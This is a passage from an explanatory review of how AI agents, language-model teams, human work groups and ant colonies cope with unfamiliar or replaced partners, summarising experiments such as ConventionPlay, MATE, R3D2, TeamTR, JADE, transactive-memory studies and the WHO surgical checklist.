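Neither ConventionPlay nor NestRL gives the agent information about what its partner can do, so the agent has to track this itself. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of recurrent agents to see whether they do this. They trained the agents in Overcooked with partners that varied in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. Neither the network nor the reward explicitly required the agents to model their partners.

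The agent had an extra action that let it choose which of the two jobs its partner worked on. To earn a high reward, it needed to find out which job the partner did faster. Agents trained with varied partners made more soup with new partners than agents without a memory or agents trained with a single partner. They were also better at giving each partner the job it did faster.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, it did no better than chance. It became more accurate as the agent watched its partner work, and was most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign jobs. Agents that had trained with the same range of partners but couldn't assign jobs stored much less about them, even less than agents that had trained with only one partner.

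When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent changed the job assignments, and soup production recovered. This is better evidence that the agent uses information about speeds than a trace of that information in its memory. An agent trained with one partner has no need to estimate speeds, but its memory of how quickly the pots filled would still reveal something about them.

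Another experiment suggests that agents can adapt to a partner without directly controlling its job. The researchers trained agents that couldn't see their partner, only their own position, direction and what they were holding. The partners prepared onions with varying reliability, and the agent apparently could not assign them a different job. Agents trained with varied partners still made 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.1 for those without a memory. Agents may therefore learn about a partner whenever the knowledge would change what they should do, and controlling the partner's job is one way to make that knowledge useful.

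These experiments concern skill more than convention. The partners accepted every assignment at once, so the agent had to learn how fast they were but never had to persuade them. If Ana could set Ben's job by pressing a button, she would need to know how quickly he fills pots, but not whether he might insist on serving.

### Reading a partner's attention

Agents can also coordinate if training gives them a shared source of information that each can interpret without learning the other's habits. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the agents' attention as that source. Its method, MATE, gives each agent a map of the parts of the scene its partner's network is focusing on, much as people follow each other's gaze.

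MATE adds Other-Play to ordinary training to discourage arbitrary choices such as "always take the red card". It also passes each agent its partner's attention map from the previous step, and rewards each agent for focusing on the objects that its partner is about to focus on, so that the signal stays tied to things both can see.

In the simplest test, two agents have seven steps to consider five cards, then each privately picks one. They score 1 if they pick the same card. Other-Play alone did no better than chance, even with familiar partners, because it removes the agents' habits without giving them anything else to coordinate on. MATE agents gradually focused on the same card and then picked it. When Benintendi and colleagues removed any one of the three additions, scores with new partners fell to about chance.

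The other two tests were a game in which agents must collect apples together and an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook can see the recipe. The table compares MATE with ordinary self-play.

| Task | Self-play, familiar partners | Self-play, new partners | MATE, familiar partners | MATE, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cards** | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| **Apples** | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
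| **OvercookedV2** | 168 | 104 | 143 | 132 |

In the apple game, MATE did better with both familiar and new partners. Time was short and several apples were equally good, so even familiar partners gained from a quick way to agree on one. The benefit in OvercookedV2 was smaller, partly because the cooks' views overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps.

MATE works only if the partner also supplies an attention map. This requirement suits the zero-shot problem, in which designers agree on a training method beforehand, but MATE wouldn't help Cleo with a partner whose attention she cannot read. Benintendi and colleagues did not test MATE with people. People follow each other's gaze, but they may not interpret an artificial agent's attention in the same way.

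### Describing the game in words

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a common basis by describing the game in text. Earlier Hanabi programs read the game as a long string of ones and zeros, and adding a player rearranges the whole string. In text, an extra player only adds a few lines about another hand. Actions are also short phrases, such as "reveal blue 2" for telling player 2 which of their cards are blue.

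Their agent, R3D2, uses a language model to turn the description of the game into one list of numbers, f(s), and each possible action into another, g(a). It estimates the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. An agent that learned to give useful hints to one teammate can then apply the same knowledge to a second, because the two actions have similar descriptions. The same network can play with any number of players from two to five.

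R3D2 still learns by self-play, without a population of varied partners. Sudhakar and colleagues report that it nevertheless cooperates with separately trained copies and with agents from other methods, which they attribute to its use of text and its network design. One possible reason is that every training run starts from the same language model, so the agents begin by grouping situations and actions in similar ways. If so, R3D2's agents share some background before training starts, as the simulated drivers did after imitating people, and text would help most with partners that have the same background.

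### What does adaptability cost?

Most of ConventionPlay's training goes into the partners. In Task-Relay, each rigid policy was trained for 15 million steps, while each follower and the final agent were trained for 7.5 million. The 30 rigid policies together needed 450 million steps, 60 times as many as the final agent. Methods such as FCP also have to train a population, so the main extra training ConventionPlay requires is for the followers. Adding more followers helped up to a moderate number, after which the gains levelled off.

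NestRL uses hand-written rigid partners, which avoids training them but requires the designer to know every recipe in advance. It then trains 10 adaptive partners for the simpler kitchen and 30 for the harder one. MATE needs no population, but the designer must list the game's symmetries and supply a program that detects important objects during training. R3D2 avoids both requirements but has to run its network separately for each possible action. In Hanabi, a player can choose from 10 possible hints with one teammate and 40 with four, and can also play or discard a card.

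Adaptable agents also lose time while they learn about a partner. In the matching game, when the partner insisted on the least valuable action, ConventionPlay agents tried other actions for three to six rounds before giving in, while most other agents gave in after one to three. With rigid partners, 95% efficiency means losing about one round in 20, and ConventionPlay's 86% means losing about three.

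Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with rigid partners at up to 5%, but it was larger in some settings. In a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay earned 74% of the maximum return with these partners, while the best alternative earned 81%.

The lost rounds can have little effect on the return, however, because the agent has most reason to experiment when its partner is playing a poor action. In the matching game with different values, ConventionPlay's average return with rigid partners was 36.6% of the maximum, only 0.9 percentage points below FCP's. With the trained followers, it was 52.6%, compared with 24.0% for FCP. On these figures, ConventionPlay has a higher average return than FCP if at least 3% of partners are trained followers and the rest are rigid. The threshold is 27% for the hand-written followers, because ConventionPlay gained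 much less with them.

Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that R3D2 gives up some of the performance of a highly specialised strategy in exchange for flexibility. MATE makes a similar trade in OvercookedV2, where it scored 24 points less than self-play with familiar partners and 28 points more with new ones. By the break-even calculation, self-play earns more on average unless at least 46% of partners are new.

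Even that comparison may make MATE look better than it is. Benintendi and colleagues also tried self-play with a larger reward for random behaviour during training. One setting scored 209 with familiar partners and 121 with new ones, though the second figure was very uncertain. If it is accurate, MATE would score higher on average than this version of self-play in this kitchen only when at least 85% of partners were new.

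## Do teams of language-model agents pay the same cost?

Language-model agents can also fail with new partners, but the reasons depend on how they came to work together. When agents built by two different companies meet without joint training, they have no shared history to lose, only habits from their separate training. Agents that trained as a team before losing a member may have adapted closely to each other, as Ana and Ben did.

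### Agents that meet as strangers

Hayler and colleagues studied the first case with small games that each isolate one coordination problem. Every agent read a description of the game and instructions to aim for a high score with independently built partners. *Text agents* played one side and chose each action during play. *Code agents* wrote, in advance, a program that could play either side.

Self-play scores mean different things for code agents and text agents. A code agent is a program paired with itself, so a single author planned both sides. For a text agent, the partners are two copies of the same model that have never agreed on a plan, so a low score already shows a failure to coordinate without prior agreement.

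The table shows average scores for programs written by five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Higher scores are better. In Brittle Bridge and Narrow Tunnel, players lose a point for every turn they take, so all the scores are negative. The last row averages the five models' separate scores.

| Game | What the players must do | Program with itself | Two programs, same model | Two programs, different models |
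|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat and Dog** | Signal which animal is present | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| **Ad Hoc Conventions** | Play a similar signalling game for ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| **Ad Hoc Conventions, scrambled** | Do the same without knowing which signal each button shows | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| **Tiny Hanabi** | Signal a card, with one best code | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| **Tiny Hanabi Fixed** | Signal a card, with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
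| **Brittle Bridge** | Take turns crossing a weak bridge | −185 | −86 | −147 |
| **Narrow Tunnel** | Pass each other at a narrow point | −11 | −24 | −22 |
| **Matrix Game** | Choose a row and a column that pay off together | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| **Permuted Levers** | Match levers for ten rounds without shared labels | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In Cat and Dog, Alice can signal to Bob with a light or give up 5 points to let him see the animal. The programs scored almost 10 when paired with themselves but about zero when paired with programs from other models. Letting Bob see the animal would have guaranteed 5.

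The results behind these averages differed widely between models. Gemini's programs scored a full 10 with each other, and GPT's scored 9.5, so each model was producing much the same code every time. With programs from other models, Gemini's averaged −1.6 and GPT's −3.0. Gemini's loss would not have shown up if its programs had been tested only with each other. Claude's programs clashed even with each other, averaging −7.5, though this figure comes from only three pairings.

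Some low scores come from a lack of skill rather than clashing conventions. In Brittle Bridge, the bridge collapses if both players stay on it for more than one turn, and they lose 1,000 points. Programs written by DeepSeek averaged −598 when paired with themselves, while those written by Grok averaged −9. DeepSeek had planned both sides, so its programs must have lacked the skill to play the game at all.

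In Permuted Levers, programs written by Claude scored only 2.3 out of 10 when paired with copies of themselves, but 9.2 when paired with other programs by Claude. A likely reason is that two identical programs respond to a mismatch in the same way, so both stay or both switch. Hayler and colleagues describe a similar problem in a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other.

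### Two "natural" signals

In one game of Cat and Dog between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, and that letting Bob see the animal would safely earn 5 points. It chose to signal anyway, reasoning that turning a light on usually stands for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 then reasoned that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean a dog, because a light is an active warning. It did not consider declining to guess, which the game allowed.

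Both agents had the rules and the payoffs, but they failed because each acted as if the other would share its own code. Hayler and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because the agents do not notice that no convention exists, or because they reason poorly about what their partner will believe. Their experiments cannot separate these two explanations.

A model with a stable idea of what is natural should at least coordinate with itself. The researchers tested this by telling each agent that its partner was an identical copy. With this information, GPT-5.2 as Alice let Bob see the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It nearly always turned the light on, whichever animal was present, so Bob could not use the light to tell which animal it was. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, also became less cautious when they saw a dog, and let Bob look only about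 half the time, down from over 95%.

Changes in wording affected the agents too, although the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models let Bob see the animal more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light rather than between on and off. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game early, and did so even more when the researchers translated the game into German. An alphabetical code is also unreliable across languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

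### Do stronger models and more reasoning help?

More reasoning helped some models and may have hurt others. The researchers gave three newer models different amounts of reasoning and recorded how often each model, playing Alice, let Bob see the animal.

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 26% | 46% | 49% |

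All three became more cautious, Claude by far the most. But the average score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, fell from 3.2 with low reasoning to 0.9 with high. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models more often inferred a convention that did not exist when they reasoned more. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 at the three reasoning levels, but each score had a standard error of about 1, so the differences could be due to chance.

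Newer or larger models were not reliably better either. GPT-5.6 Sol let Bob see the animal much less often than GPT-5.2 had, and the very large Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than the small Qwen3-14B. Gemini did improve. In a later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice with every partner, which suggests that it always let Bob see the animal.

These percentages measure how cautious a model is, not how well it would score. Signalling is the better choice once more than 75% of partners share Alice's code, so a model that always signals could do well with copies of itself if they use the code consistently.

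### When words help strangers agree

Language models have one advantage over agents that learn from scratch because they can read the names of things. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal it by playing A or C. The two codes are equally good, and a safe move, B, earns 8 without any code. Most programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. They averaged 9.5 even with programs from other models, while methods without access to the names would get 8 from the safe move.

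The same habit lowered scores in the original Tiny Hanabi, where only the reverse code, with A for 2 and C for 1, always earns the maximum of 10. Some programs used this code and others kept to alphabetical order, so the average score between models fell to 6.5. In another game, the agents had to choose between a lever worth 1.01 and one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro always chose the more valuable lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

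A shared vocabulary therefore helps only if it suggests one answer. When a game's payoffs and labels suggest different answers, agents also need to agree on whether to follow the payoffs or the labels.

In the game Hint-Guess, one player shows a card to indicate which of the other player's cards is the target. Text agents matched human scores and used similar reasoning, such as ruling out cards that would have called for a more obvious hint. Code agents did poorly because they relied on arbitrary rules about the order or position of the cards.

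Reasoning also helped when success required both players to depart from a safe routine. In one game, Alice can see whether Bob's lever would release a tiger or a trampoline, but Bob can see only whether she jumps. If she jumps, Bob should infer that the lever would release a trampoline, and pull it. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods usually got stuck with Alice never jumping and Bob never pulling the lever, while several language models found the better plan by reasoning about both players together.

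### Written principles for strangers

Hayler and colleagues gave agents a shared set of written principles, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. Under their handwritten version, an agent should reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify such a plan, the agent can ask whether it could replace the signal with an equivalent one, or whether two similar players could swap roles. These tests are close to Lewis's idea that a convention must have an alternative.

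The table shows how the principles affected text agents playing with copies of themselves.

| Game | Model | Score without | Failures without | Score with | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat and Dog** | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.8 | 53% | 5.0 | 0% |
| **Cat and Dog** | GPT-5.2 | 4.5 | 9% | 5.0 | 0% |
| **Ad Hoc Conventions** | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 4% | 50.0 | 0% |
| **Ad Hoc Conventions** | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 16% | 50.0 | 0% |
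| **Tiny Hanabi** | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.4 | 23% | 8.2 | 5% |
| **Tiny Hanabi** | GPT-5.2 | 8.9 | 10% | 7.6 | 18% |
| **Brittle Bridge** | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | 14% | −15.9 | 30% |
| **Brittle Bridge** | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | 10% | −13.7 | 10% |

The principles worked best in Cat and Dog. In a separate test with four models, every pairing scored exactly 5 with the principles. The average over all pairings was 3.3 without help and 4.3 when the agents had seen examples of good play in three other games. Each pairing played only five games.

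In Ad Hoc Conventions, the principles were too cautious. The players have ten rounds, so they can try out a code and keep it if it works. Without the principles, Grok earned almost the maximum of 100. With them, it took the safe option every time, which avoided failures that had happened in only 4% of games but cut its score to 50. The researchers call this under-coordination, and note that off-belief learning would have the same weakness because it treats every past action as random.

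Brittle Bridge needs a temporary division of labour, in which one player crosses while the other waits. Either could go first, so any choice is arbitrary under the principles. Grok failed twice as often with the principles, but its average score improved because the type of failure changed. Seven collapses in 50 games would account for almost all of its original loss. With the principles, its average was too high for even one collapse, and the failures came from both players waiting.

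Code agents benefited less. In Cat and Dog, the average score between different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it fell from 9.5 to 7.1, because the principles discouraged an alphabetical code that had been working.

The researchers also had a language model write and revise principles automatically. The resulting text, about a third as long as the handwritten version, instructs agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved Grok's results as a text agent more than the handwritten version did, but helped other models only modestly. Neither set of principles improved scores in a small version of Hanabi, where players often disagreed about whether a hint meant "play this card".

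Designers have to agree on such a text beforehand, although some of its advice can work without agreement. For example, if Alice lets Bob see the animal, any competent agent in Bob's role can guess correctly, even without having read the principles.

### Can agents recover during the game?

Feedback can help strangers build a convention only if they use it. In Ad Hoc Conventions, letting the partner see the answer in all ten rounds would earn 50 points. Programs written by different models averaged only 25.5, although they could have used the results of early rounds to fix a clash.

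The programs averaged 51.2 in the scrambled version, which should have been harder. In that version, Alice presses a button without seeing which signal it shows Bob, so they can't use alphabetical order as a code. This may have pushed the programs to learn from feedback, while programs in the simpler game could commit to a code at the start. But the averages are too uncertain to be sure that the two versions differ.

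Code agents face an extra difficulty because they write the whole plan before meeting any partner. Hayler and colleagues found that even programs revised to follow the principles rarely handled unusual cases. A text agent can reconsider at every turn, and the two tested in Ad Hoc Conventions averaged 83 and 96. However, each played with copies of itself, so their scores can't be fairly compared with those of programs written by different models.

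### Retraining one member of a team

Agents that have trained together can gradually become unfamiliar to one another. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language models that take turns adding to a shared text. When one agent learns to write differently, the others have to work with messages they haven't seen before.

A common way to train such a team is to record some conversations, then use them to update the agents one at a time. By the time the last agent learns, the recordings show how its teammates used to behave. Let δ be the limit on how much each update may change an agent's messages, and n the number of agents. In Xie and colleagues' analysis, each earlier update adds a possible error proportional to √δ, so the possible error from old recordings grows as

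√δ × n(n − 1)/2

This limit is 3√δ for three agents and 28√δ for eight. TeamTR avoids the problem by recording new conversations before every update. The remaining penalty comes from each agent's own update and grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Both are upper limits on the error, not predictions of the loss.

The researchers tested this with teams of small, identical models on 500 mathematics problems. Teams of two scored almost the same with old recordings (82.1%) as with new ones (83.5%), but teams of eight scored 58.7% with old recordings and 87.9% with new ones. In a separate experiment with three larger models, new recordings required about 11% more text. Keeping a team's members adapted to each other can therefore take few extra resources, if somebody retrains them.

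### Replacing a member of a trained team

Xie and colleagues also replaced an agent outright in a team of three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Halfway through training, they replaced the smallest model with one that had 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, immediately fell by about 18 percentage points, although the new model was larger and from a newer generation.

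They then removed possible causes one by one. The table shows the immediate drop and the final accuracy after further training. Each row adds a change to those above it.

| Change | Immediate drop, in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| **Same system prompt for every agent** | 12.1 | 67.5% |
| **No separate block of reasoning in messages** | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| **Same format for using tools** | 6.2 | 76.8% |
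| **Newcomer first trained to imitate its predecessor** | 2.9 | 85.3% |

The first three changes, which concern how agents receive instructions and write messages, removed about two-thirds of the drop. These formats are also conventions, since another format would have worked if everyone had used it, but they govern how agents communicate rather than who does which task.

The last change was to train the newcomer on 500 situations from the old team until its messages were close enough to its predecessor's. This removed another 3.3 points of the drop. The training may have taught the newcomer the old agent's role, its writing style or both, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from a clash of roles. The order of the changes could also affect how much each appears to contribute.

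The stronger newcomer first learned to imitate a weaker model, then went on learning with the team. After the same amount of further training, this team did better than one that had started again from scratch.

A clearer test would train two teams by the same method from different random seeds, then swap the agents in matching positions. The agents would all use the same formats and have similar skills, so a large drop in performance would be better evidence that the teams had divided the work differently.

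### A team of small models against a stronger newcomer

A newcomer's skill might make up for its lack of shared history. *JADE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares skill with shared history in a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A planner chooses the steps for each question, such as breaking it into parts, rewriting it for the search engine or choosing the most useful documents, and other agents, called executors, carry them out. All the agents use the same 7-billion-parameter model, with a different prompt for each role, and learn from a shared reward based mainly on the final answer.

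After training, Chen and colleagues kept the planner and replaced the executors. The table shows F1 scores on two sets of questions. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| Executors | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained 7B model** | 36.1 | 46.2 | 41.1 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 54.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 55.5 | 58.1 | 56.8 |
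| **7B model trained with the planner** | 59.5 | 57.0 | 58.2 |

The small trained executors did slightly better on average than GPT-4o, a much stronger general model from 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting to each other matters more than general ability, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o did better on HotpotQA, which needs several steps of reasoning, and the small executors had also trained on the task itself. They may, for example, have learned to give short answers that suit the F1 score, which would help with any planner.

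Executors trained with a different planner would be a better comparison. If they did much worse than the original executors under this planner, practice at the task could not explain the gap. Without this comparison, the results show that a small team can make up for its lack of general ability through training, but not how much of that training went into its members learning one another's habits.

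### Agents that exchange internal states

Some teams pass their internal numbers to each other directly instead of writing text, which saves time but ties each receiver to one sender. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the sender changes but the receiver and the connection stay fixed. They tested two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on mathematics problems (MATH) and tasks in a simulated household (ALFWorld). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

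| Task | Receiver | Original sender | No message | Replacement sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH** | Qwen | 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **MATH** | Llama | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| **ALFWorld** | Qwen | 23.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| **ALFWorld** | Llama | 19.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The replacement preserved at most a tenth of the benefit of communicating, and none of it in the household task. The scores without a message, which serve the same purpose as the run-alone test on kitchen agents, show that the receiver relied almost completely on its partner.

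This is an extreme version of a private code. A person who joins a team can usually read a colleague's notes, even if the abbreviations are unfamiliar, but a connection trained on one model's internal numbers can make little use of another's. We can't tell from the failure whether the replacement could have done the sender's job, because the receiver never got its message in a usable form.

Zhu and colleagues place a fixed model, called the Bridge, between senders and receivers. Each model needs one trained connection for sending to the Bridge and one for receiving from it. When a model is replaced, the team trains only the connections it doesn't already have. Connecting ten models directly to one another would take 90 one-way connections, while connecting them through a shared Bridge takes only 20.

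Accuracy with matching connections averaged 14.8% in mathematics and 27.3% in the household task across eight combinations of small models. So communication can still work after a replacement. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because the combinations differ. The researchers also describe a faster mode that appears to build the receiver's input from the task instructions, without using the sender's internal states. Good results in that mode would be weak evidence that the sender and receiver were cooperating.

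### Do separate roles improve the answers?

Replacing a specialist matters less if the team never needed specialists. Xie and colleagues report that, in recent evaluations, teams of language models often do worse than a single strong model given several attempts.

Their own results suggest that assigning roles adds little on its own. On nine tests, they compared three ways of training a team of three 8-billion-parameter models. Teams with assigned roles scored 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points higher than teams whose members only debated the answer. But debating teams with a judge beat the teams with assigned roles on all nine tests. A judge is also a role, so the benefit may have come from having a judge settle disagreements rather than from splitting the work.

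All these teams did far better than one such model trained alone. On the 2024 AIME problems, role-playing teams scored 69.9%, while the best single model scored 41.3%. However, the single model had only one agent's share of the training budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of teamwork.

In JADE, adding an agent that selects documents helped only after the agents had trained together. It lowered the average score from 41.7 to 41.1 when the executors were untrained, but raised it from 57.1 to 58.2 after joint training. Both effects are small. JADE describes the first pair of scores as coming from before training, but elsewhere gives the same scores for a trained planner with untrained executors, so it isn't clear whether the planner had already been trained.

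JADE also shows that agents can specialise without having separate skills. Its planner and executors share one set of weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they see. Agents with shared weights failed to divide the work in Mao and Perrault's orchard game, but JADE's prompts assign each agent a job. If one agent stopped working, the designer could fill its role by giving another copy of the model the same prompt.

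The division of labour in JADE also depended on how heavily its use was penalised. Chen and colleagues deducted points for each round of planning and each search. When both penalties were moderate, the team stopped breaking questions into parts after about 100 training steps. It settled on searching once and answering straight away, and its scores fell sharply.

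## What happens when human teams or ant colonies lose specialists?

A designer can replace one of JADE's agents with another copy of the same model, but a human team can't copy a member who leaves. The team may also lose knowledge that the others never learned because that person already had it.

### Who knows what?

Psychologists call this way of dividing knowledge *transactive memory*. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, define it as a group's shared division of the work of learning, storing, retrieving and communicating information. The idea was first used to describe couples. If one partner handles the bills, the other doesn't need to know when the rent is due, only whom to ask.

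Researchers often shorten the definition to "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon object that this leaves out that members must know different things, that they need working habits for passing new information to the right person and getting it back later, and that the system keeps changing. Members' ideas of who knows what affect where they send new information, and these exchanges in turn update those ideas.

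Transactive memory seems to help teams. Lewis and Herndon describe a 1995 experiment in which groups did an electronics assembly task. Groups whose members had trained together remembered more of the task, coordinated better and performed better than those whose members had trained individually.

### When only one member changes

Kyle Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, compared laboratory groups that kept all their members, groups that replaced one member with a newcomer, and groups whose membership changed completely. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) report in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* that the groups with one newcomer did worst.

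The completely changed groups did not do worst, as they should have if unfamiliarity alone caused the loss. Lewis and colleagues explain that the remaining members kept using the structure they had developed in their original group. Argote and colleagues add that these members tended to ignore what the newcomer could contribute and expected the newcomer to fill the departed member's role.

For example, suppose Ana knows the soups, Ben knows the bread and Dev knows the sauces. Ana leaves, and her replacement, Cleo, is an expert baker who knows little about soup. Ben knows some soup recipes, so it would be best for Cleo to take over the bread and Ben the soup. But if Ben and Dev put Cleo in Ana's place, they will ask her about soup and never about bread. Three strangers, by contrast, would have to find out what each of them knew before they could start.

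In a supplementary study, researchers told the remaining members, before they started the task, to reflect on what the group knew, and this prevented the problem. Reflection doesn't teach anyone a new skill, so the groups must already have had the knowledge they needed but used it badly. Lewis and Herndon report that these groups did better than groups whose membership hadn't changed. A fair comparison would also give the unchanged groups time to reflect, since that might help them too.

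In *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*, Kush (2016) trained 68 groups of three to build circuits, in ways designed to give some groups strong transactive memory and others weak. Some groups then had to work with a replacement. Groups with strong transactive memory suffered less from the change, although Kush had expected them to suffer more because their members relied on each other more.

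Groups with weak transactive memory did worse after a replacement unless their members changed roles. Kush controlled the training and the replacements, but the groups apparently decided for themselves whether to change roles, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the kitchen example, where keeping the old roles does harm when a newcomer has different strengths. Members who know each other well may even find it easier to reassign roles.

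### A structure that newcomers can see

Argote and colleagues tested whether a simpler structure would make newcomers easier to absorb. They gave 109 four-person groups two problem-solving tasks, one similar to computer programming and one creative. In some groups, all members could text each other (six channels). In the others, three members could text only the fourth, the hub (three channels). In half of the groups, a newcomer replaced a randomly chosen member halfway through.

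The fully connected groups did better than the groups with a hub while membership was stable, but worse after a member was replaced. This is clear experimental evidence that an arrangement can help a human group while its members stay and hurt it when one leaves.

Argote and colleagues explain that fully connected groups can adapt the work to each member's abilities, but a newcomer can't easily see how they have done so. In a group with a hub, the newcomer only has to learn that everyone reports to one person. Groups with a hub also sent more messages per channel, especially after a replacement, and this helped them rebuild their transactive memory. Kush, who reports the same experiment, found that it made little difference whether the person who left was the hub or one of the others.

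The researchers imposed these structures, so the experiment doesn't show that groups would have developed them on their own. They also chose tasks in which a newcomer's ideas could be useful. In a kitchen that makes the same soup all day, new ideas are less useful, and a replacement might lower output under either structure.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Some surgeons operate at more than one hospital, so researchers can test whether experience at one hospital improves their performance at another. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) found that a heart surgeon's performance at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not with the number done at other hospitals (quoted in the blog Healthcare Economist, 2009).

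Suppose two surgeons each perform 200 operations a year. One does them all at Northside Hospital, and the other does half there and half at Southside Hospital. Huckman and Pisano's result suggests that the first surgeon would do better at Northside, even though both have the same amount of practice overall.

They conclude that surgeons' performance is not fully portable between hospitals, and offer preliminary evidence that surgeons benefit from familiarity with a particular hospital's assets, which could include its staff, equipment and routines. Part of what looks like a surgeon's own skill may therefore be knowledge of local conventions, such as how the nurses lay out the instruments. Practice at other hospitals may still help a little, with an effect too small to reach statistical significance.

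An observational study like this cannot establish causation. A hospital may send more patients to a surgeon who gets good results there, so good results could lead to more practice as well as result from it. Surgeons may also treat sicker patients at one hospital than at another, and researchers can adjust only for the risks that hospitals record. Even if practice does improve results, the overall pattern doesn't show whether colleagues, equipment or routines matter most. Moving surgeons between hospitals at random, some with their usual team and some without, would help separate these explanations.

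Kush cites a 1996 laboratory experiment by Moreland, Argote and Krishnan in which people who switched groups lost the benefits of transactive memory.

### A checklist for strangers

Hospitals can't always keep operating teams together. *The Impact of Personalised Surgical Caps on Teamwork and Communication*, a review of research on these teams, notes that some members may never have met and that surgeons can rarely name more than half of the staff in the room.

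The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, introduced in 2008, gives such teams a common procedure. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* describes its 19 items, which the team goes through in three stages: when the patient enters the operating room, just before the operation and at the end. Members state their names and roles, and confirm aloud that they have completed critical steps, such as giving antibiotics and checking that equipment is available. The surgical, anaesthetic and nursing staff each have their own part of the list, so newcomers can tell from their profession what to check.

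The checklist is also a convention, since a different list could have done the same job, but it is a public one that over 4,130 hospitals in 122 countries require. A nurse who changes hospitals may have to learn where the instruments are, but will probably know when the team will stop and what it will ask.

The best-known evidence comes from an evaluation in eight countries, which *Professional teamwork and communication in the operating room* summarises. It covered about 4,000 patients before hospitals introduced the checklist and about 4,000 afterwards. The rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

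These are large improvements, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the hospitals over the same period. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from helping strangers coordinate, since a reminder to give antibiotics would also help a team that had worked together for 20 years.

The main drawback is that the whole team has to stop three times per operation, even when its members know each other well. Staff may respond by skipping items, and *Interventions to facilitate interprofessional collaboration in the operating theatre* reports that teams don't always use the full checklist. Results for teamwork are mixed. The systematic review *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* lists one study in which teamwork and the safety climate improved, and another in which the teamwork climate did not change significantly and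 staff often failed to follow the checklist. The review also describes an experiment with a different checklist, for a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics. Staff who used it showed better non-technical skills but reported more stress.

### Ants that replace missing workers

Many ant colonies have a large number of idle workers. To test whether they serve as a reserve, Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017), in *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?*, removed ants from 20 colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, which averaged 65 workers each. They painted every ant with its own combination of colours, filmed each colony for five minutes a day over three days, and recorded what each ant was doing in every second of film. On average, the ants spent 17% of their time on tasks such as foraging and caring for the young, and 61% standing still.

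The researchers removed a fifth of the workers from each colony and filmed the rest one and two weeks later. The table shows how the ants' average behaviour changed.

| Ants removed | Colonies | Time spent active | Time spent inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most active fifth** | 5 | No significant change | No significant change |
| **Most inactive fifth** | 9 | No significant change | Fell and stayed lower |
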